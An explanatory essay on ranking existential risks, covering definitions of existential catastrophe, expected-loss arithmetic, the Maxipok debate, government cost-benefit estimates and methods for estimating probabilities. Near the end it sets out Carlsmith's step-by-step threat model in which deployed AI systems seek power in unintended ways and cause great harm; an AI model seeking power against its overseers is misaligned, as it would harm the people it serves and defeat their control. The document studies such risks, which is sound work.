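# Ranking existential risks by probability and severity

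## What existential risk, probability and severity mean

Existential risks are threats that could end humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. The usual candidates include asteroid impacts, nuclear war, engineered pandemics and advanced artificial intelligence. People have worried about some of these for a long time, but Beard and Torres (2024) find in their history of the subject, *Ripples on the Great Sea of Life*, that a unified field of study emerged only in the last two decades. Nobody can work on every threat at once, so people in the field need a way to rank them. For example, they might ask whether, over the next century, a 0.2% chance of human extinction should rank above a 10% chance of a disaster that kills one person in ten.

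The disaster ranks first by expected deaths, but extinction may well rank first if we count only the chance of losing humanity's whole future. That depends on how often civilisation would never recover from a disaster of that size. The arithmetic is easy, and most of the difficulty is in working out what the words and percentages mean.

### Existential and global catastrophes

An existential catastrophe is human extinction, or another event that permanently destroys most of humanity's potential. The idea goes back to the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose *Existential Risks* (2002) applied the term "existential risk" to any risk whose bad outcome would wipe out intelligent life originating on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". The term can now mean either the probability of an existential catastrophe ("existential risk this century is 5%") or a hazard that could cause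 one ("nuclear war is an existential risk").

*Concepts of existential catastrophe* (Greaves, 2023) gives several reasons not to define existential catastrophe simply as human extinction. Humanity will go extinct eventually whatever anyone does, if only because the universe will run down, so the catastrophe has to be *premature* extinction. It also wouldn't be a disaster in itself if humans evolved into another intelligent, sentient species. The more serious problem is that the definition leaves out cases where humans survive but lose most of what they could have had. Survivors of a nuclear war might live at subsistence level permanently, with advanced technology never returning. A totalitarian regime might take permanent control of the whole world, or extreme climate change might permanently reduce the number of people the Earth can support.

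Greaves deals with such cases by using extinction as a benchmark. On one of the definitions she considers, an event C is an existential catastrophe if

E[V] − E[V | C] > α × (E[V] − E[V | X]).

V is the value of how the world goes, and E[V] is its expected value, the average over all the ways things might go, weighted by their probability. The bar means "given that", so E[V | C] is the expected value given that C happens. X is the immediate, painless extinction of humanity, and α is some large fraction. So C has to lower expected value by a large fraction of the amount that extinction would. Greaves suggests 90% for α but thinks 50% would also be reasonable, because the concept is about that vague.

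Oddly, this version can count the discovery of an existential catastrophe as an existential catastrophe itself. If the public learns that a dictatorship has secretly made itself permanent, expected value given that discovery is very low, even though the damage happened earlier. Greaves therefore leans towards a causal reading, in which the test is what C would cause rather than what it would reveal. She doubts that the looser reading would misdirect any resources, and either reading works for ranking hazards.

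An existential catastrophe need not kill anyone, so a count of deaths can miss one entirely. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, list permanent human disempowerment alongside extinction and irreversible collapse. They point out that disempowerment could happen gradually, with people alive and even prosperous throughout.

A *global catastrophe* is a disaster that does serious harm worldwide, whether or not humanity recovers. Definitions differ widely on how much harm counts as serious. *Extinction of the human species*, a research review (ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2025), cites two thresholds. Nick Bostrom and Milan Ćirković proposed 10 million deaths or $10 trillion of damage, while the Global Challenges Foundation uses the death of 10% of the world's population. With 8 billion people alive, 10% is 800 million, eighty times the first threshold's death toll. By the review's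 estimates, the 1918 influenza killed between 17.4 million and 100 million people, or 1–5% of the population at the time, which meets the first threshold but not the second. Two estimates of "the probability of a global catastrophe" may therefore refer to very different events.

### Scope, intensity and probability

In the 2002 paper, Bostrom described the size of a risk along three dimensions. *Scope* is the number of people at risk, *intensity* is how badly each of them would be affected, and *probability* is the best current subjective estimate of how likely the bad outcome is. Scope can be personal, local or global. Intensity can be endurable, meaning that people can recover or find ways to cope, or terminal, meaning that the outcome kills them or irreversibly cripples their prospects. Combining scope and intensity gives six categories. Among personal risks, a stolen car is endurable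 and a fatal crash is terminal. The local examples are a recession in one country, which is endurable, and a genocide, which is terminal. Thinning of the ozone layer is global and endurable, while existential risks are global and terminal.

Bostrom uses "endurable" as a technical term and notes that it doesn't mean acceptable. A conventional world war counts as endurable because humanity could eventually recover.

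*Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (Bostrom, 2013) refined the grid. It added scope categories for harm across many generations and harm across all or almost all future generations. It also renamed "intensity" to "severity", which still meant how badly the affected population would fare. Calculations of expected loss need a broader definition of severity that includes scope, namely how bad the whole outcome would be if it happened, on a stated measure such as deaths or lost future value.

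The grid sorts outcomes, but a single hazard can have more than one possible outcome. Some nuclear wars would be endurable in Bostrom's sense, and others might be terminal. In 2002 he counted nuclear war as an existential risk so long as nobody can be sure that humanity would survive it. But to rank it, we need to know how likely a terminal nuclear war is.

### What a probability of extinction means

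Extinction can happen only once, and it hasn't happened yet, so a probability of 0.2% cannot be a record of how often it occurs. For one-off events like this, Kaplan and Garrick's paper on engineering risk, *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk* (1981), distinguishes frequency, the result of repeated trials, from probability, a degree of confidence. Frequency serves only to calibrate the scale of confidence. A blindfolded draw from a well-mixed basket of 1,000 numbered coupons shows how the scale works. Someone who gives extinction a probability of 0.2% is as confident that it will happen as that the draw will produce one of two particular coupons. Giving a disaster a probability of 10% means being as confident in it as in drawing one of a hundred particular coupons.

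On this view a risk can be real at one time and turn out later never to have had any physical basis. Before the first atomic test there was some concern that the explosion would ignite the atmosphere. Physicists now know that it could not have done so. Bostrom still counts the test as an existential risk at the time, because people had to decide with the knowledge they had. The 2013 paper ties the idea down a little more: the relevant probability is roughly the confidence that an ideally reasonable observer would have on the available evidence. So a guess can be wrong even though no frequency exists to check it against. (Betting odds, which reveal people's confidence about elections, are little help here. As Bostrom remarks, nobody could collect on a bet that humanity will die out.)

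### Why every probability needs a period

A probability of catastrophe means very little until someone says "by when". ÓhÉigeartaigh's review contains a good trap for the unwary. One figure in it, which comes from the survival record of the genus *Homo*, puts the probability of extinction from natural causes below 1 in 870,000. Another, from the philosopher Toby Ord, puts the probability of an impact by an asteroid more than a kilometre across at 1 in 120,000. The asteroid figure looks about seven times as large. But it covers a century, and the extinction figure covers a single year. Over a century, 1 in 870,000 a year comes to about 1 in 8,700, which is nearly fourteen times the asteroid figure. (Even then the two are not strictly comparable: one is a ceiling on extinction from all natural causes, the other the chance of an impact that humanity might survive.)

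To convert a yearly risk into a century's, start with survival. Let p be the probability of catastrophe in any one year, given that humanity has got that far, and suppose that p stays the same throughout. The chance of getting through one year is 1 − p. The chance of getting through a hundred in a row is (1 − p) multiplied by itself a hundred times, and the chance of at least one catastrophe is whatever remains:

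probability over a century = 1 − (1 − p)^100.

The best-known example is the 0.1% yearly extinction risk in the Stern Review, a 2007 British report on the economics of climate change. This compounds to 1 − 0.999^100, or about 9.5%, over a century. *Current Estimates for Likelihood of X-Risk?*, an online post that makes this conversion, rightly describes the 0.1% as an upper-bound modelling assumption, so it is not a measurement of the danger.

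Multiplying p by 100 gives nearly the same answer when p is small (10% instead of 9.5% here), but it overstates the risk more as p grows. A yearly risk of 1% means a risk of about 63% over a century, whereas multiplying gives 100%.

The weak point is the assumption that p is constant. *Extinction risk and longtermism*, a reply to the philosopher David Thorstad, applies the 0.1% yearly risk to longer periods and gets a 99.3% chance of extinction within 5,000 years and less than one chance in 22,000 of lasting 10,000. Those figures depend on the rate never changing and being exactly right. If the yearly risk is instead equally likely to be 0.2% or zero, the average is still 0.1%, and the risk over a century barely changes, from 9.5% to 9.1%. But the chance of lasting 10,000 years rises from almost nothing to about one half. Assuming a constant rate therefore matters little for rankings that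 cover a single century.

### Expected loss

Probability and severity combine in a single number, the expected loss:

E[L] = P(E) × E[L | E].

L is the loss, on whatever measure one has chosen. The letter E has two meanings. In front of square brackets it means "the expected value of", as in Greaves's definition, and elsewhere it is the event, such as a nuclear war. So P(E) is the probability that the event happens in the stated period, E[L | E] is the average loss if it does, and E[L] is the expected loss before anyone knows whether it will. There is no term for the case in which the event does not happen, because L counts only losses that the event causes.

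The average matters because the same event can cause losses of different sizes. For example, an imaginary war has a 10% probability of breaking out. If it does, there is a 75% chance that it kills 100 million people and a 25% chance that it kills 500 million. The average loss if war breaks out is 200 million deaths, and the expected loss is 10% of that, or 20 million.

Probability multiplied by severity is a standard sense of the word "risk". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists it as one of several, and notes that people commonly measure the severity of an accident by the number of deaths. Kaplan and Garrick find "probability times consequence" misleading because it equates an unlikely, enormous disaster with a likely, modest one. A 0.2% chance of losing 8 billion people and a 2% chance of losing 800 million both have an expected loss of 16 million, but few people would call them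 the same risk. Kaplan and Garrick prefer to keep the full list of scenarios, each with its own probability and consequence. Writing out that list first is useful even for someone who plans to multiply, because it shows what went into the total.

### Three invented hazards

The hazards and numbers in the following example are made up. The example covers one century and a world of 8 billion people. Each hazard strikes at most once and kills only people now alive.

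- Hazard A is rare and final. It has a probability of 0.2% and kills everyone.
- Hazard B is likely and usually survivable. It has a probability of 10% and kills 10% of people. If it happens, there is a 1% chance that humanity never recovers. This last figure is B's *non-recovery probability*.
- Hazard C has a probability of 20%, kills 0.1% of people and cannot end humanity by itself. (Its main importance is that it makes A and B likelier, which the figures below leave out.)

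Expected deaths are the probability multiplied by the number of people killed. That is 16 million for A (0.2% of 8 billion), 80 million for B (10% of 800 million) and 1.6 million for C (20% of 8 million).

An event's direct existential risk is its probability multiplied by the chance that it ends humanity or permanently ruins its prospects. That risk is 0.2% for A (0.2% × 100%), 0.1% for B (10% × 1%), and zero for C.

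| Hazard | Probability over the century | Deaths if it happens | Chance of no recovery if it happens | Expected deaths | Direct existential risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2% | 8 billion | 100% | 16 million | 0.2% |
| B | 10% | 800 million | 1% | 80 million | 0.1% |
| C | 20% | 8 million | 0% | 1.6 million | none |

B combines two scenarios, a 9.9% chance of a disaster from which humanity recovers and a 0.1% chance of one from which it doesn't. Only the second is an existential catastrophe. If non-recovery is about as bad as extinction and recovery leaves little lasting damage, learning only that B had happened would lower the expected value of the future by roughly 1% as much as extinction would, far below the 50% or 90% in Greaves's test. B meets both thresholds for a global catastrophe. C, with 8 million deaths, meets neither unless it also does $10 trillion of damage.

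The order is B, A, C by expected deaths and A, B, C by direct existential risk. The hazards and their probabilities are the same in both rankings, so A and B change places because the measure of severity differs. B is fifty times as likely as A. Measured in deaths among people now alive, A is ten times as bad as B, so B's expected deaths are five times A's. Measured by the chance of permanent ruin, A is a hundred times as bad, so B's direct existential risk is half of A's. The deaths measure leaves out people who would have been born had humanity survived, and the existential measure leaves out 800 million deaths if humanity later recovers.

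## Choosing a measure of severity

In 1984, the philosopher Derek Parfit asked how much worse extinction is than a disaster that some people survive. He compared three outcomes: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's population, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Each is worse than the one before, and Parfit asked which of the two differences is greater. He thought most people would choose the difference between peace and the 99% war, but he believed the difference between 99% and 100% was very much greater. The EA Forum, a discussion site for effective altruists, reproduces the comparison on its reference page *Ethics of existential risk*.

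If only deaths count, Parfit is wrong. With 8 billion people alive, the first step costs 7.92 billion lives and the second costs 80 million, so the first is 99 times as big. His answer depends on people who have not been born. Civilisation is a few thousand years old and the Earth may stay habitable for another billion, so the last 80 million deaths would also take away nearly all the history that humanity could have had. (This assumes that the surviving 1% would eventually recover.)

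### When probability alone decides

Bostrom drew a practical rule from this kind of reasoning. MacAskill and Assadi (2026), who argue against the rule in *Beyond Existential Risk*, trace it to his paper "Astronomical Waste". There he told utilitarians who want to maximise total happiness that minimising existential risk should be "priority number one, two, three and four". He later extended the advice to anyone acting out of impersonal concern. This rule of thumb, which he called Maxipok, is to maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe.

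Maxipok treats all OK outcomes as equally good and all existential catastrophes as equally bad, so a hazard matters only for its probability of causing such a catastrophe. Hazards can then be ranked by how much they contribute to *total existential risk*, a concept from Toby Ord's book *The Precipice* (2020). It is the probability that at least one existential catastrophe happens in a given period, from any cause. EA Forum's *Total existential risk* states the underlying premise that permanent collapse may be somewhat better or worse than extinction, but both are incalculably worse than a future in which humanity achieves its full potential.

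Small differences in severity would not matter to the ranking, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose full potential is worth 100, extinction 0, and a permanent collapse between −2 and 2. The loss from an existential catastrophe is then between 98 and 102. Severity could reverse the order of two hazards only if their probabilities were within about 4% of each other, and nobody can estimate the chance of extinction that precisely.

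If the invented hazards A and B are independent, total existential risk is 1 − (0.998 × 0.999), or just under 0.3%. Removing A would leave 0.1% and removing B would leave 0.2%, so A ranks above B, as it does by direct existential risk.

### How the definition changes the ranking

The equal-severity premise is easier to defend on a strict definition of existential catastrophe. If the threshold α in Greaves's test is 90%, every catastrophe on the list is at least nine-tenths as bad as extinction. If α is 50%, the list could include a 0.15% chance of something half as bad as extinction and a 0.1% chance of extinction itself. The first hazard ranks higher by probability but lower by expected loss, because half of 0.15% is 0.075%, which is less than 0.1%. A looser definition therefore includes more hazards but makes probability a worse guide to their ranking by expected loss.

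The choice of definition can also remove a hazard from the list. Greaves imagines a totalitarian regime that takes over the world and has about a 1% chance of ever being overthrown. If the "potential" in the usual definition means the best future that is still possible, the takeover destroys almost none of it, since a wonderful future remains possible. If severity depends on the value humanity actually goes on to lose, the takeover is a catastrophe 99 times in 100. If it depends on the loss of expected value, the takeover is a catastrophe as soon as it happens. If such a takeover had a 1% probability this century, it would add nothing to total existential risk on the first reading, 0.99 percentage points on the second and 1 point on the third. Greaves rejects the first reading and prefers the third, but the second would work just as well for ranking risks.

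She also wants the loss to be permanent. Her example of a temporary loss is a sadist who creates an astronomical number of people this century, all tortured throughout their lives, after which everything returns to normal. Expected value could fall as far as it would with extinction, but humanity's later prospects would be intact. She calls the case unrealistic and doesn't mind that the definition excludes it. A permanent version would still be on the list, and would be far worse than most other entries.

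### Outcomes worse than extinction

Extinction reduces the value of humanity's future to zero, but a future full of suffering could be worth well below zero. The EA Forum calls such a future a hellish existential catastrophe and acknowledges that it breaks the equal-severity premise. On the scale above, a future worth −100 is a loss of 200, equivalent to two extinctions, and a future worth −10,000 is equivalent to 101. A hazard that led to the latter would outrank A even if it were only a hundredth as likely.

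It is hard to say where a scale of severity should stop, because a terrible future could apparently be made larger and worse without limit. MacAskill and Assadi describe a future in which all the resources of the solar system support huge numbers of beings in excruciating pain. A decision-maker can leave that future alone or gamble on a technology that will either end civilisation painlessly or produce a hell with ten times as many victims. A hell ten times larger seems about ten times worse, although a paradise ten times larger doesn't seem anything like ten times better. If so, the gamble is worth taking only if the chance of the painless end is above 90%. (The paper prints the condition as a chance below 0.1, which appears to be a slip.)

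The best reply is that hazards that could end in a hellish future are special cases. An asteroid impact or a pandemic that kills everyone leaves nobody to suffer, so we can still rank such hazards by probability. A hazard that could end in a hellish future can have a separate entry with its own severity. This is a reasonable fix, but it requires an estimate of how bad that future would be, and there is no agreed way to make one.

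The reply also assumes that extinction is a great loss. As Greaves notes, views that put a very strong priority on reducing suffering may not support that claim, and some people think early extinction would be good on balance because of what humans do to other animals. People with these views would need a different benchmark, though many of them would still want a totalitarian takeover on the list.

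### Technologies that raise both risk and value

A technology can make catastrophe more likely and also make the future better if catastrophe doesn't come. Ord's example, repeated on the EA Forum, is artificial intelligence. It adds to existential risk if its developers fail to align it with human interests, but it could also bring humanity closer to its potential. Total existential risk includes the danger such a technology adds but leaves out these benefits.

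*Beyond Existential Risk* has a formula that separates the two effects. Let P₀ be the chance of avoiding existential catastrophe if one does nothing and P₁ the chance if one acts. K₀ and K₁ are the average values of the future in each case, given that no catastrophe happens. With the value of a catastrophe set at zero,

change in expected value = (P₁ − P₀) × K₀ + P₁ × (K₁ − K₀).

The first term is the action's *existential impact* and the second is its *trajectory impact*. Suppose a technology lowers the chance of avoiding catastrophe from 90% to 88% but raises the value of a surviving future from 100 to 105. Its existential impact is −0.02 × 100, or −2, and its trajectory impact is 0.88 × 5, or 4.4. The technology produces a net gain of 2.4, even though it adds two percentage points to total existential risk.

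A defender of Ord's measure can answer that the benefits might come later. Bostrom argued in "Astronomical Waste" that, for the kind of utilitarian he had in mind, cutting existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years. If people can wait until the technology is safe, they keep the 90% chance and still get a future worth 105, for an expected value of 94.5. Building it now gives 92.4, and never building it gives 90. This is a good answer when waiting is possible and not too dangerous, but it fails if the technology must be built now or never.

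Another option is to treat missing the benefit as a catastrophe too. Greaves discusses *existential eucatastrophes*, events that raise expected value about as much as existential catastrophes lower it, and suggests friendly advanced AI and the settlement of space as possible examples. Suppose the future is worth 100 with some great advance and 20 without it, and the advance has an even chance of happening. Expected value is then 60. Losing the advance for good would lower it by 40, two-thirds as much as extinction would, so the loss would count as an existential catastrophe under a 50% threshold but not under a 90% one. However, Greaves thinks one could reasonably leave a failure ever to settle space off a list of catastrophes, because it may not be an *event* in the ordinary sense.

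The objection weakens verdicts on technologies more than it weakens rankings of hazards. In the example with 100 and 105, a catastrophe destroys only 5% more value in the world with the technology than in the world without it.

### Futures between success and failure

MacAskill and Assadi's main target is the idea that the future will be either a near-total success or a near-total failure. In their central example, advanced bioweapons give small terrorist groups the ability to kill everyone. A strong world government would reduce the risk of extinction from 1% to zero, but it would also permanently lower the value of civilisation by 5%, through more authoritarian control and less cultural and moral diversity. Without the government, expected value is 99% of what a safe and free future would be worth. With it, expected value is 95%. Maxipok recommends the government anyway. (The two options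 would break even at an extinction risk of 5%.)

Bostrom wrote that the concept of existential risk is most useful when likely scenarios "fall relatively sharply into two distinct categories", very good and very bad, and less useful when they vary continuously. MacAskill and Assadi call this two-category view *Dichotomy* and consider three arguments for it.

Bostrom suggested that any sufficiently good civilisation may drift towards the best possible one over time. MacAskill and Assadi reply that an immortal dictator might learn what is good and not care, or might avoid learning it so as not to have a change of heart. People might also become so rich that they run out of selfish uses for their wealth and spend the rest on doing good. But some selfish wants never run out, such as the wish to be richer than everybody else, and some people would spend the rest on ever more temples to their god.

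Dichotomy might also hold if value has a ceiling low enough for most surviving civilisations to get close to it. This has some common-sense support, since a hundred billion free and wonderfully happy people already sounds close to the best possible outcome. Few of us would give that up for a 0.1% chance of something better and a 99.9% chance of extinction. But the ceiling has to be high enough that humanity isn't already near it, and a ceiling on goodness doesn't limit badness. There are roughly 10^22 star systems within reach. If one happy solar system is nearly the best possible outcome, while hells get worse in proportion to their size, then even a probability slightly above 1 in 10^22 of the worst hell would make humanity's survival bad in expectation, and there would be no reason to follow Maxipok.

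The remaining argument is that the best use of resources is so much better than the alternatives, perhaps a thousand times better, that any future without it is nearly worthless by comparison. MacAskill and Assadi are agnostic about this. One survey offers some support, since over half the respondents rated their most intense experience at least twice as intense as their second most intense. But perceived brightness and loudness rise only with the logarithm of the stimulus, and pleasure may work similarly.

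I think MacAskill and Assadi's strongest point is that different groups may divide up the future's resources. If the groups that use them best control 30%, the future gets about 30% of its possible value, even if the best use is a thousand times better than the others. The share could also be any other percentage. The division could last, because star systems may be easier to defend than to attack, and advanced AI could enforce a constitution indefinitely. They consider a permanent settlement of this kind at least as likely this century as extinction.

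A commenter on *Against Maxipok*, an online summary of the paper, replies that the heuristic may be valuable as a rule of thumb even if the strong claim is false.

A better reply is that ranking existential risks against each other doesn't require all of Dichotomy. Suppose the values of surviving futures are spread evenly between 20 and 100, with an average of 60. Extinction by asteroid and extinction by pandemic would each lose 60 on average, provided neither is more likely to cut off the better futures. Surviving futures can vary in value by any amount without affecting the ranking, as long as the catastrophes are about equally bad.

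The objection does show that a list of existential risks can leave out things that matter more than some of its entries. A 10% chance of permanently losing 5% of the future's value is an expected loss of 0.5%, more than twice hazard A's, but it would not appear on the list because 5% is far below Greaves's thresholds. MacAskill and Assadi propose a wider category, *grand challenges*, for events where people's decisions could change the expected value of the future by at least 0.1%.

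### Counting only people now alive

Many people don't accept that failing to create future generations would be an enormous loss. They can use a simpler measure of severity, the number of living people a catastrophe would kill, which would usually be very large for an existential catastrophe. Ord includes the present among five moral grounds for reducing existential risk, alongside the future, the past, civilisational virtues and humanity's cosmic significance. But the stakes are much smaller on this measure. *Why I think The Precipice might understate the significance of population ethics* argues against Ord that preventing an irrevocable collapse can matter on views that give no weight to creating new people, but far less than on some views that do.

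It may still matter enough to justify a lot of spending. Shulman and Thornley's *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* makes the case with the US government's ordinary cost-benefit methods. It defines a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people. For the next century, it uses Ord's estimates of 10% for an AI catastrophe, 3% for an engineered pandemic and 5% for a full-scale nuclear war. If the three are independent, the chance of at least one is 1 − (0.90 × 0.97 × 0.95), or about 17%. Spread evenly over ten decades, that is about 1.85% per decade. The world has fewer than 9 billion people, so if 5 billion die, each person has at least a 5 in 9 chance of being among them. An American's risk of dying this way over the decade is therefore about 1%, roughly ten times the risk of dying in a car accident.

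They then propose a set of precautions, including better protective equipment, prototype vaccines, monitoring of wastewater for new pathogens, and research on AI safety. They put the cost at less than $400 billion over ten years and expect it to cut the decade's risk by at least 0.1 percentage points. The benefit comes out as follows:

1. A cut of 0.1 points in the risk of catastrophe lowers each American's risk of death by about 0.055 points.
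2. Across 330 million Americans, that saves 181,500 lives in expectation.
3. At $7 million a life, the low end of the US Department of Transportation's range, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
4. Discounted at 7% a year for ten years, this comes to $646 billion.

The $7 million comes from what people will pay for small reductions in risk. If 10,000 people would each pay $700 to remove a 1 in 10,000 chance of death, together they would pay $7 million to save one life on average. About 80% of the benefit, or $517 billion, goes to Americans already alive, and their benefit alone exceeds the programme's cost. Shulman and Thornley regard these assumptions as cautious. If the programme cuts the risk by 0.5 percentage points, and a life is valued at the department's main figure of $11.8 million with a 3% discount rate, the benefits are more than 20 times the cost.

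The weakest assumption is the 0.1 points, which is a judgement about what the programme would achieve. On the cautious figures, the programme breaks even at about 0.06 points, or 0.08 if only living Americans count, so the margin is fairly small. The death toll is also uncertain. Ord's figure for AI is a probability of existential catastrophe, and it may overstate the chance of 5 billion deaths because humanity could permanently lose control of its future without that many people dying. The estimate for pandemics understates the chance, because it leaves out those that would kill billions without ending humanity's prospects.

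Shulman and Thornley prefer this argument partly because treating the loss of future generations as overwhelming would require governments to make extreme sacrifices today for tiny reductions in risk. Governments might have to cut Social Security and medical care to pay for underground colonies whose residents never leave, which voters would reject. Shulman and Thornley think a policy based on ordinary cost-benefit analysis would reduce existential risk by almost as much. The main exception is spending that does little for people now alive, such as on refuges to help civilisation recover. They think governments should fund this only as far as citizens are willing to pay.

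A measure based on present lives can support action on all the large hazards but rank them differently than total existential risk does. Hazard B kills 800 million people and has the highest expected deaths of the three, but it falls below the 5 billion threshold in Shulman and Thornley's definition of a global catastrophe. They note that their precautions would also help against smaller disasters and that their calculation omits this benefit.

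### How much the future has to count

Somebody who cares about both present lives and humanity's future can put them on one scale. Let F be the weight given to losing humanity's future, measured in equivalent deaths and added to the deaths of people now alive. Each hazard's score is its expected deaths plus its direct existential risk multiplied by F:

- A scores 16 million + 0.002F.
- B scores 80 million + 0.001F.
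- C scores 1.6 million, whatever F is.

B starts 64 million ahead of A, and each unit of F reduces that lead by 0.001. A therefore ranks first only if F is more than 64 billion (64 million ÷ 0.001).

| Weight on losing the future (F) | A's score | B's score | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16 million | 80 million | B |
| 8 billion | 32 million | 88 million | B |
| 64 billion | 144 million | 144 million | tie |
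| 1 trillion | 2,016 million | 1,080 million | A |

Sixty-four billion is eight times the number of people alive, so ranking A first requires more than a mild concern for future people. But it is small compared with the number of people who could be born. If the population stayed at 8 billion and people lived for 80 years, 64 billion people would be born in the next 640 years. Anyone who gives each of those lives the same weight as a death today, and expects humanity to last more than 640 years, should rank A first. Anyone who gives a future life 1% of that weight would need to expect humanity to last more than 64,000 years. Those who care only about people now alive set F at zero and rank B first.

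The crossover also depends on the estimates. If A's probability is 0.15% instead of 0.2%, F has to exceed 136 billion for A to rank first. If it is 0.1%, the two hazards carry the same direct existential risk, and B ranks first no matter how much weight the future gets.

Using a single F for both hazards again assumes equal severity, because it treats them as destroying the same amount of future value. If B's permanent collapse were only half as great a loss as extinction, B would score 80 million + 0.0005F, and A would score higher once F exceeded about 43 billion. If the collapse left survivors in such misery that it was twice as great a loss as extinction, B would score 80 million + 0.002F, which would be higher than A's score for any value of F.

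## Estimating how likely each catastrophe is

The probabilities for hazards A, B and C were invented. Real ones are hard to estimate because there are no past human extinctions to count. In *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood*, Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020) reviewed 67 published estimates across 13 kinds of hazard. They rated the methods on rigour, treatment of uncertainty, ease of use for small research groups, and usefulness for policy. Every method scored low on at least one of these criteria.

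The method used to estimate a catastrophe's probability depends mostly on the hazard. Astronomers can track asteroids, while people who estimate the risk from AI rely largely on opinion. A ranking that includes both therefore compares numbers produced in very different ways.

A few estimates use no evidence about hazards. According to the *doomsday argument*, any given person is unlikely to be among the first 5% of all humans who will ever live, so humanity probably won't last vastly longer than it already has. Estimates from versions of this argument range from a less than 2.5% chance of extinction within 5,100 years to a 20% chance within a century. Beard and colleagues think such arguments can at most provide a starting estimate to revise with evidence. These arguments don't help rank hazards, because they estimate only the total risk of extinction, not the risk from each hazard.

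### The survival record

*Homo sapiens* has existed for at least 200,000 years, which would be very surprising if nature were very dangerous. Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, turn this into a number. They assume a constant extinction rate μ per year, so that the chance of surviving t years is

P(survive t years) = e^(−μt).

For small yearly risks, this is nearly the same as multiplying (1 − p) by itself t times. If the risk is 1 in 10,000 a year, the probability of surviving 200,000 years is e^(−20), or about 2 in a billion. (The paper gives 1 in 200 million, which doesn't match its own formula.) Anyone who believes natural hazards are that dangerous must also believe that humanity has been extremely lucky.

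Humanity's 200,000 years of survival can be used to estimate a ceiling on the risk of extinction from natural hazards. A risk of about 1 in 14,000 a year, or 0.7% a century, would make surviving that long a one-in-a-million event. If survival only has to be a one-in-ten event, the ceiling falls to 1 in 87,000 a year, or about 0.1% a century. The true risk could be far below either ceiling. This method covers all natural hazards at once, including any that nobody has thought of, which adding up a list of known hazards would miss.

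An obvious objection is survivorship bias: only a species that has lasted long enough to develop science can study its own past, so every species that does will find that it survived. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tested how much this matters by adding a step, such as the origin of language, that humans must pass before they can study their past. If the step can happen by chance at any time, the one-in-a-million ceiling rises by a factor of only about 1.2, however unlikely the step is. The effect is small because, if species like ours typically died out after 1,000 years, the rare ones that developed science would mostly have done so very early. They would look back on about 1,000 years of history, whereas humans look back on 200,000.

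The bias becomes severe only if the step takes a fixed time. If science always needs 200,000 years to develop, every observer will see at least 200,000 years of past survival, whatever the risk was. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues find a fixed time implausible because nearly all biological and cultural change involves some chance.

The argument works for natural hazards because our ancestors faced them too, at rates that were probably no lower than today's. It doesn't work for new technologies because their record is too short, or nonexistent if they haven't been built yet. If nuclear weapons had carried a 1% risk of human extinction in each of the 81 years since 1945, humanity would still have had a 44% chance of surviving. Our survival is therefore weak evidence against even a 1% yearly risk.

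Some natural hazards have changed as well. Air travel can now spread a new disease, and ÓhÉigeartaigh cites Seth Baum's warning that the bound leaves out how old threats might interact with the fragile systems of modern civilisation. The bound also covers only extinction. Early humans had no global civilisation to lose, so we can't use their survival to estimate how often a civilisation would collapse permanently.

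### Counting past events

Researchers can estimate a frequency for hazards that have struck before, but the results are less solid than they look. ÓhÉigeartaigh cites an estimate that eruptions on the scale of Toba, which erupted about 74,000 years ago, happen once every 60,000 to 6 million years, which is a chance of between 1 in 600 and 1 in 60,000 per century. That range covers only the chance of an eruption. Volcanologists doubt that a single eruption could kill everyone, and estimating the chance that one would requires a method other than counting past eruptions.

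A different problem is that a short record may contain no examples of a rare catastrophe. If asteroids of a certain size have a 0.4% chance of hitting the Earth in any year, there is a 67% chance that a century of records contains no impact, and a simple count would then put the risk at zero. Beard and colleagues describe a remedy from the risk analyst Gordon Woo, which is to count near misses too, because asteroids that passed close by are evidence about how often one will hit.

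When the feared event has never happened, researchers often extrapolate from smaller ones. They have to assume how an event's frequency depends on its size, and that assumption can determine the answer. Suppose that 10% of outbreaks of some kind kill more than a million people. Under a *power law*, each tenfold increase in deaths might make an outbreak ten times rarer, so 5% would kill more than 2 million and 0.01% would kill more than a billion. Under an *exponential* distribution, each extra million deaths makes an outbreak ten times rarer, so 1% would kill more than 2 million and the chance of a billion deaths would be 1 in 10^1000, which is effectively zero. With a few dozen outbreaks on record, it would be hard to tell 5% from 1%. Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie fitted a power law to deaths from biological attacks, while another study fitted an exponential distribution to influenza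 pandemics.

The blogger titotal concludes in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain* that past data are mostly unreliable in the extreme range that matters for existential risk. AI is the clearest case because it has caused too few deaths for anyone to fit a trend. Even if a trend could be fitted, it would describe current systems, while the worry is about later ones.

Beard and colleagues rate extrapolation and other simple models low on everything except ease of use. They add that such models appeal most to people who are overconfident about the historical record.

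### Models of causes

Another approach is to break an unprecedented event into steps and estimate each one. Rose Hadshar, who has compared published estimates of AI risk, sets out the chain that the philosopher Joe Carlsmith used for harm from power-seeking AI by 2070:

1. It becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems with advanced abilities that can plan and act strategically (65%).
2. There are strong incentives to build and deploy them (80%).
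3. It is much harder to build systems that never seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that do but still look attractive to deploy (40%).
4. Some deployed systems do seek power in this way and cause great harm, for example more than $1 trillion of damage (65%).

Each percentage assumes that the earlier steps have happened, so the chance of all four is 0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65, or about 14%. Carlsmith's figure for the whole path to existential catastrophe was 5%. Breaking the estimate into steps lets critics say exactly which step they reject, but small differences at each step can change the result a lot. Someone who puts each step ten percentage points lower gets 6% for all four, and someone who puts each ten points higher gets 25%.

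Estimates of the same risk can differ enormously, even when they use the same model. Beard and colleagues describe two teams that estimated the risk of a pandemic from laboratory research on influenza. Both teams multiplied the chance of a laboratory infection by the chance that it escapes, but their results differed by a factor of more than ten million.

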